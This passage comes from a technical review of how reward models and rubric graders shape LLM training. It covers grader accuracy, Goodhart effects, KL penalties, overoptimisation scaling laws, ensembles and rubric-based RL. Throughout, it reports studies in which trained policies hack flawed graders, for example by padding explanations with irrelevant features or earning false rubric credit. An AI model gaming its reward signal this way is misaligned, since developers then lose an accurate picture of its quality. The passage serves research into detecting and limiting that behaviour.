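where $N$ is the number of verdicts, $p_i$ is the grader's mark divided by 10, and $q_i$ is the average of the reference models' marks on the same scale. If the reference mark is 10 and the grader gives 7, it gets 0.7 for that criterion, while a grader that simply says "met" gets 1. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from the formula.

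For the other two design choices the paper tested, the more accurate option usually trained the better policy. A grader that gave its verdict before its reasons was the most accurate in five of eight settings and produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Grading all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. The paper is good evidence that accuracy can fail to predict training results, but not that developers should prefer inaccurate graders.

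### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a policy gives four answers to the ibuprofen question equally often. The table shows each answer's true quality out of 10 and its scores from four imaginary graders. The last row shows the average quality of answers after training, calculated from the first section's formula for the best possible policy with a penalty $\tau$ of 2.

| Answer | True quality | Flat grader | Narrow grader | Wrong at the top | Wrong at the bottom |
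|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: warns of both risks | 9 | 5 | 5.3 | 7 | 9 |
| C: warns only about the kidneys | 7 | 5 | 5.2 | 9 | 7 |
| D: only says to ask a pharmacist | 4 | 5 | 5.1 | 4 | 1 |
| B: says the drugs are safe together | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average quality after training | 8.12 | 5.25 | 5.42 | 7.26 | 7.99 |

Average quality before training is 5.25. The narrow grader ranks every pair correctly but hardly improves the policy, while both graders that make a mistake improve it a lot.

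### Only differences within a prompt count

The flat grader can look accurate if a developer pools scores from many prompts. It might give 5 to every answer here, 9 to every answer to an easy question and 2 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores would then closely track true quality across prompts, but they would never help train a policy to produce the better of two answers to the same prompt.

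Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in scores (81% for the reference scores) was between prompts. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given.

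Pairwise benchmarks avoid this problem because they compare answers to the same prompt, but easy pairs can also inflate their results. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82. The share of pairs that GPT-5 ordered correctly, excluding ties, rose from 68% to 88%, even though GPT-5 was no better at choosing between the original four answers.

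The experiment tested only best-of-n with a fixed grader and involved no training. But the same reasoning should apply to training, because methods such as GRPO also compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

### Ties and small gaps

If a grader gives every answer to a prompt the same score, no answer is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores in Landesberg's test, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When GPT-5 was asked to compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test, which used four answers per prompt and accounted for the cost of grading.

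Fewer ties may also explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, since marks out of 10 reduced ties between answers in all eight combinations of policy, grader and subject. But another of their results casts doubt on how much ties matter. When GPT-OSS-20B graded one of the models on medical questions with yes-or-no verdicts and no reasons, ties rose from 35% to 69% of pairs, and 39% of prompts gave no signal. The trained policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the grader gave reasons first. A policy can apparently learn enough from the remaining prompts, at least in training runs of this size.

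Small gaps slow learning for a similar reason. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured the spread of a grader's scores by their variance over the answers that the policy gives to a prompt:

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. The researchers proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts. In the table, the true scores have about 735 times the variance of the narrow grader's scores, so the minimum time is about nine times as long with the narrow grader.

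They then trained a small model with six reward models, after putting their scores on the same scale. One was perfectly accurate, but the researchers had reduced the gaps between its scores. The true quality of the policy's answers rose much more slowly with this reward model than with others that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the improvement in true quality was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy.

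High variance alone doesn't make a good grader. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise as much. Fast early improvement also matters less in a long training run, where an inaccurate reward model's lead can disappear. For best-of-n, the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

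### Which errors do the most harm?

The last two graders in the table each put one pair in the wrong order, but swapping the two best answers does far more harm than swapping the two worst. Training makes high-scoring answers common, so an error among them affects much of what the policy produces. The last grader scores Answer B, the dangerous one, too high but still below average, so training makes it rarer.

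Shang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified model of training, where an error on an answer that scores below the policy's average is usually harmless unless the answer is one of the best. They used this to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes when all the worse answers score below the average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with those results was still below 0.4.

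Wen and colleagues found the same tendency by testing reward models on answers of different quality. The most informative pairs for PPO compared one of the best answers with a middling one. For best-of-n, which changes the policy's output less, they compared a middling answer with a poor one.

A grading error can even help training. If a model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, scoring the mediocre answer accurately can make it so common that the model almost stops giving the excellent one. Shang and colleagues tested this by training a model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start with a verb. When they gave half marks for following one instruction, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding only answers that followed both could work better. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start,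 both scoring methods tended to work well. Finer scores therefore don't always improve training, even though they reduce ties.

### What a useful benchmark would measure

A useful benchmark would start with the developer's own policy and training prompts. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy being trained, so no single ranking can suit every developer. Answers from the policy also show whether the grader can distinguish better from worse among the answers it will have to score. But Wen and colleagues found that drawing test answers from the policy did not consistently improve predictions of training results. Including more answers per prompt did, even when the total cost of labelling stayed the same.

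The benchmark would use several answers of similar quality for each prompt and report how often the grader picks the best one, how often it ties and how widely its scores vary. It would count errors among the best answers separately, and report results by subject so that a failure on drug interactions would be visible even if the average were good. The reference judgements would have to come from people or tests that can detect such failures. Wen, Razin, Shang and their colleagues mostly used another reward model as the true standard, which makes experiments affordable but can't reveal errors that both models share.

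A developer choosing between two good graders would still need to run some training with each, because even the improved measures predict the results poorly. Which grader turns out better can also depend on how long the training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained one policy with a grader they had specially trained to judge answers and another with the off-the-shelf version. When the graders reasoned before each verdict, the policy trained with the special grader reached the higher peak, a quality rating of 803. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

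## What happens to a signal's reliability when a model is trained against it?

Training changes the answers a grader scores, so a grader that was reliable beforehand may not stay reliable. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much reliability the grader loses depends on the kind of errors it makes. Some errors only reduce the benefit of training, while others can make the model worse.

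### Selecting for a high score also selects for error

Suppose each answer's score $U$ is its true quality $V$ plus an error $X$. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Now draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the expected score of the chosen answer is 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Only half of this is quality. For normal distributions centred on zero,

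$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

and here the two variances are equal, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77. On a random answer, the grader's error averages zero. A developer who checked the grader on random answers and then trusted its score for the winner would expect twice the quality that they got.

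Even so, drawing 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the expected quality of the winner from 1.77 to 2.72. Noisier grading slows the improvement without reversing it. If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, quality would make up only a fifth of the winning score, and the best of 100 answers would have an expected quality of 1.12.

### When quality falls again

Quality can fall only if the errors are occasionally enormous or depend on how good the answer is. Suppose another grader scores 999 of every 1,000 answers exactly right but gives the remaining one a huge bonus for something irrelevant, such as a phrase it has learned to reward. The bonuses vary far more than the quality of the answers does. Once a batch contains such an answer, an overrated answer wins, and its quality is no better than average.

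| Answers drawn | Quality of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The second grader gives better results when choosing from up to 100 answers. It has a 74% chance of making no errors in a check on 300 typical answers. But when it chooses from 10,000 answers, its choice is no better than a random one.

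*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If such errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, answers with extremely high scores are no better on average than random ones. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, as normal errors are, quality keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, provided that quality has no upper limit.

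Light tails don't help if the errors depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the grader looks unbiased. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, and those that score above 3 have an average of only 0.34, because most of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers that the grader happened to overrate. (The paper gives zero as the limit for ever higher scores. The average actually creeps back up towards 1, but it never gets past that, however strict the selection.)

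Quality can also fall below its starting level. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025), quality averages 1 and cannot be negative, the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, and worse answers tend to receive larger errors. Selecting for high scores then drives quality to zero.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

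A KL penalty can fail completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the old model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so only one in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A new model could give such answers once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the old model would be only about 0.0003. By comparison, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.6. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would need a KL divergence of at least 50.

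The penalty therefore hardly discourages this policy, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty wouldn't rule out such a policy, not that training would find it. A score with a fixed maximum, such as a mark out of 10, rules it out, though such a score can still contain errors that depend on quality.

A KL limit works better when tails are light. A small KL divergence then allows only small changes in the average score and average quality, so it limits both harm and benefit. If the errors are also independent of quality, quality will keep rising as the developer weakens the penalty.

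To find out which case applies, the researchers examined two public reward models. One gave 16,000 texts written by a chat model scores that were approximately normally distributed. The researchers then searched for text that this reward model would score as highly as possible. Using the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average score but require a KL divergence of more than 13, so it would be a poor way to exploit the reward model. They may have missed higher-scoring text, and both reward models are small and old. But the results suggest that heavy tails were not the usual cause of falling quality, and that errors that depend on quality are a more likely cause.

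### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is reasonable if its scores correlate with true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck.

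A positive correlation isn't enough to prevent this, because training depends mostly on the highest scores. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact change in average quality for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength $\tau$:

$$\Delta V = \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(V,\; \frac{e^{U/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{U/\tau}]}\right)$$

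The covariance and the average are taken over the old model's answers. Quality falls below its starting level exactly when its covariance with the exponential of the score is negative, even if its covariance with the score itself is positive.

Suppose half of the old model's answers have quality 0 and score 0, 49% have quality 1 and score 1, and the last 1% have quality −1 and score 3. The correlation between score and quality is 0.73, and average quality is 0.48. Training with $\tau = 1$ raises average quality to 0.56. With $\tau = 0.5$, it falls to −0.05, and with $\tau = 0.2$ it is close to −1, because almost every answer now has quality −1 and score 3. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar case and propose that experts label answers that training could make common, as well as typical ones.

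Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

This uses the ratio of new to old probability, where KL uses only its logarithm, so it grows much faster when a policy favours answers that were once very rare. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence is 0.0003 and the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if score and quality have correlation $r$ under the base policy, then

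$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the base policy and $\sigma$ the standard deviation under it. With a correlation of 0.8, a one-standard-deviation rise in score guarantees a rise of at least 0.5 standard deviations in quality if the chi-squared divergence is 1. If the divergence is 4, the same rise in score guarantees nothing.

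A test on language models used a larger reward model to measure true quality. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a small difference given the KL results' standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The improvement was much larger in a simulation of insulin dosing, where a small change in each dose can lead to very different blood sugar later. There the researchers penalised changes in the situations the policy reached, not just in its individual actions. In every test, however, they used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, which a developer usually can't do.

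### The classic measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the team replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score along the way.

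The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on batches of up to 60,000, where it still made accurate predictions.

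Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues link the $\alpha$ term to random error, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's. They attribute most of the gold score's fall to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers, such as rewarding extra length long after it has stopped helping. They also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which their models could not do.

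Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation and its relatives. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a rise and fall with rubric scores. But imperfect proxies can also produce other curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery, according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026).

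### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model of the problem. There is a large collection of possible answers, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$ from an old policy that chose answers without information about their quality. The average gain in quality, $\Delta$, then satisfies

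$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof finds one limit from the KL budget and another from the data, and the smaller of the two applies.

For the KL limit, note that the quality of the old policy's choice is just a random draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality in information theory restricts how far any average can move when the KL divergence is at most $K$. In this case, it gives

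$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit rests on a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. Since qualities are independent, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. Of the compared answers, at most $2pM$ suit the prompt on average. The policy can't do better than always picking the best of them. A similar calculation shows that the expected gain is at most

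$$\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$, and the smallest value of this expression is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both arguments still hold when raters' choices are noisy.

Because of the logarithm, more data increases the possible gain very little. With $p = 0.01$ and a large enough KL budget, the gain is at most $3.90\sigma$ with 100,000 comparisons and $4.45\sigma$ with a million, an increase of about 14% for ten times as much data. If the developer uses best-of-100, which has a KL divergence of 3.6, the limit is $2.69\sigma$ with either amount of data.

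Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. They recommend a KL budget of roughly $\log(pM)$. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so this is more useful as a guide to how the budget should grow with the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget should rise by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The bound caps the gain but doesn't predict how quality changes when a policy exceeds the recommended budget.

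To test the rule, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy achieved at any $n$.

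For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Across all proxy sizes, with and without noisy labels, it explained between about 95% and 99%. Curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted far worse. But a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when that proxy was trained on noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but it supports the exact formula less strongly.

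The experiment also does not confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the mathematical model, comparisons are useful only for choosing among the answers they cover. In the experiment, every test prompt was new, so the proxies succeeded by generalising to unfamiliar answers. The mathematical model represents generalisation only through $p$, the overlap between the answers that suit different prompts. The experiment tested only best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of a fixed set of answers, without training a policy.

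### An experiment with an exact true reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, didn't need a gold model because they chose a task in which a program can compute the true reward. The task uses sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it is trying to use. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find exactly which features determine each decision. A model has to explain a decision by citing features. Its true reward, called faithfulness, is highest when it cites the features that matter and no others.

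Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against various flawed graders for 150 steps. One grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It didn't penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight features for a decision that depended on three. This grader's score on the held-out test reached 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

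The table shows faithfulness after training with several graders. Where there are two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Grader used in training | True faithfulness (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|
| Exact true reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact, but with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Checks only that cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the final decision | 0.714 |
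| 5% random errors about which features the model cited | 0.821 |
| 30% random errors about which features the model cited | 0.641 |

The grader with a missing rule scored explanations much too low but usually ranked them correctly, so it did little harm. The grader that checked only the final decision soon gave every explanation full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

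Random errors at the 30% rate did as much damage as the sufficiency grader. But the noisy grader's score was only 0.456 at the end of training, so a developer would have known something was wrong, while the sufficiency grader's high score would have looked like success.

The researchers repeated the comparison in ten more runs with different software, models and settings. The sufficiency grader produced a less faithful model than the exact reward in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven. The gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and five attempts to explain why it was smaller failed. The sufficiency grader therefore seems reliably worse than the exact reward for this task, but it is unclear by how much.

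### What a stand-in for human judgement leaves out

Explaining access rules is a narrow task. For open-ended answers, most researchers still rely on gold models. With these, they can measure how well a proxy matches the gold model when a model is trained against the proxy, but not whether the gold model reflects what people want.

Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people actually intend, and they call this the main limitation of their work. The peak in a gold score therefore may not be the point at which people benefit most. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack even their "true" reward, so they did not train a language model directly on it.

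Even when measured correctly, an average success rate can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a simulated robot against a learned visual reward could make it succeed more often overall but also handle the wrong object more often. A developer who watched only for a fall in the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object errors.

Studies with people have so far covered fewer stages of training. In the reading and programming experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, human evaluators judged the models' answers only before and after training. The evaluators' error rate rose, but the experiments don't show when. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and full policy training next.

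### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls during training, a developer can try to stop training near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training signal keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Gao, Aouad and their colleagues could find the peak in quality because they had gold scores. A developer can have people judge the policy at intervals, but this finds only the peak in those people's approval. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled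 limit on optimisation. Their argument is a reason for caution, but developers can't use it to work out where the limit should be.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about an agent that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. In their mathematical model, almost any objective chosen without information about people's wishes leads a highly capable agent to outcomes far worse than doing nothing useful. Avoiding this requires either an impractical amount of information about those wishes or a limit on the agent's capabilities. They prove that the right limit both prevents catastrophe and produces good outcomes, but finding that limit would also require knowledge of the true goal.

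Developers can also pause training to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. If the reinforcement learning formula above applied anew in each of $k$ rounds, this would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Retraining would correct some of the proxy's failures on unfamiliar answers but not the loss from random error. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but didn't test it, and the formula can't hold for very short rounds because it implies that the gain can grow without limit.

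### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the best-of-100 example, one reward model gives an expected quality of 1.77. An average of five with independent errors gives 2.29, close to the 2.51 from a perfect grader. If all five share half of their error variance, the average gives 1.98, and an unlimited number of such models would give at most 2.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved the corresponding result for training with a KL penalty. A large ensemble performs as well as the true reward if its members' errors average to zero, but errors that all members share remain.

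Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with 25 reward models of the same size for each task. The models differed only in the random choices made during their training, and were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two models from different pretraining runs (the first stage of training, on general text) disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of the models.

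Ensembles of five reward models gave better results than single reward models, especially when each member came from a different pretraining run, but they did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. All the members had learned to reward the same features, so their scores did not correct one another.

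AI grades can also become less reliable when a model is trained against them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned mathematics from the combined verdicts of several language models. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the combined reward continued to rise. Combining the verdicts made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse in accuracy.

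### Scoring uncertain answers pessimistically

A more cautious ensemble lowers an answer's score when its members disagree. If five reward models give scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, the mean is 5. The median is 4, and the mean minus one standard deviation is 3, so a single high score has less influence under either rule. Eisenstein and colleagues tried all three rules, as well as taking the lowest score. The lowest score generally worked worse than the others, so a more cautious rule isn't always better.

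The exact-reward experiment offers some support for leaning towards low scores. Arunkumar and colleagues compared graders after allowing for how often each ranked explanations wrongly and how many training steps it affected. Graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. The researchers attribute this to inflated scores rewarding something the policy can learn to produce, such as padding, while unfairly low scores mostly waste good answers. The ratio was 3.2 in the replication, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

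Lowering an answer's score when reward models disagree can't correct an error that they all make. If all five models give a dangerous answer the same high score, the standard deviation of their scores is zero and the answer loses no points.

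## Do detailed rubrics hold up under training?

A reward model gives an answer a single number, which doesn't show whether the answer scored well for its accuracy or its length. With a rubric, developers can read the criteria, see which ones an answer met and change a weight that looks wrong. Each criterion is also narrow, and a grader can often answer a narrow question more reliably than a broad one. Researchers therefore hoped that rubrics would be harder to exploit than one overall score.

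Gunjal and colleagues were also optimistic because rubrics seemed to extend a method that already worked. Checking a mathematical answer against the correct one amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion. The first results were good. Qin, Xie and colleagues report in *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) that training on rubrics gave scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, the set of health conversations with physicians' criteria, than training on an overall rating.

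But a policy can raise its rubric score without improving. It can exploit a grader that misapplies the criteria, or meet the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured these two effects separately.

### A weak grader and a strong one

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four separate runs. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, graded the other. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers at intervals, but its grades were not used in training.

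On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

An agreement rate of 83% overstates how reliable the weak grader's credits are, because most of the agreement is on criteria that the answers didn't meet. The weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. The panel judged that the untrained model met roughly 29% of criteria. At that rate, the weak grader would credit about 33%, and nearly a third of its credits would be wrong before training began. By the same calculation, about 16% of the strong grader's credits would be wrong.

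### Measuring false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart to find out what training was teaching it. They looked only at criteria that the training grader credited in the later version but not in the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

An invented rubric for the ibuprofen question shows how this works:

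| Criterion | Weight | Credit before | Credit now | Panel members who agree now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that lisinopril may work less well | 1.0 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Warns about the kidneys | 1.0 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Refers the user to a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.3 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Suggests checking blood pressure at home | 0.3 | No | No | 0 of 3 |

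The three new credits have a total weight of 2.3. The panel unanimously rejects only the first, so the exploitation rate is 1.0/2.3, or 43%. The painkiller credit doesn't count as false, because one panel member accepts it.

The researchers calculated the rate on 300 test prompts in each subject:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
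| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger models did no better. With the weak medical grader, the rate for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even if the model isn't earning more false credits, because false credits make up a larger share of the new ones as it runs out of real improvements. But the medical model also stopped improving according to the panel, whose scores rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36 while the weak grader's scores kept rising.

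Scores on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its figures give about a fifth.) The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weak grader still left the model better than it started on this test, but the last 250 of the 450 steps lowered its score overall.

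### How graders give credit by mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits and had a smaller model sort the descriptions into three kinds.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, the grader might credit an answer that mentions only the kidneys when the criterion requires warnings about both the kidneys and blood pressure. In 35% of cases, the grader credited something the answer only implied, for example by treating "ask a pharmacist first" as a warning that the two drugs interact. In the remaining 29%, the grader accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim, such as "painkillers can have side effects" when the criterion required a mention of kidney damage.

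The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of rubric grading rather than one model's blind spots. That may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every error, which could have made the graders' mistakes look more alike.

Splitting compound criteria would prevent many errors of the first kind. However, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that splitting them as finely as possible makes the reward worse, and recommends stopping at the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Another precaution is to remove the passage that a criterion requires and grade the answer again. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses this test to find "vacuous credit", which is credit the grader still gives after the passage is removed.

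### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three expensive graders throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each test prompt. They then measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell(y_i \mid x_i) - \ell(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)\big]$$

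Here $y_i$ is an answer the policy wrote to prompt $x_i$ while it could see the rubric $C_i$, $N$ is the number of answers, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns to answer the same way without the rubric as with it.

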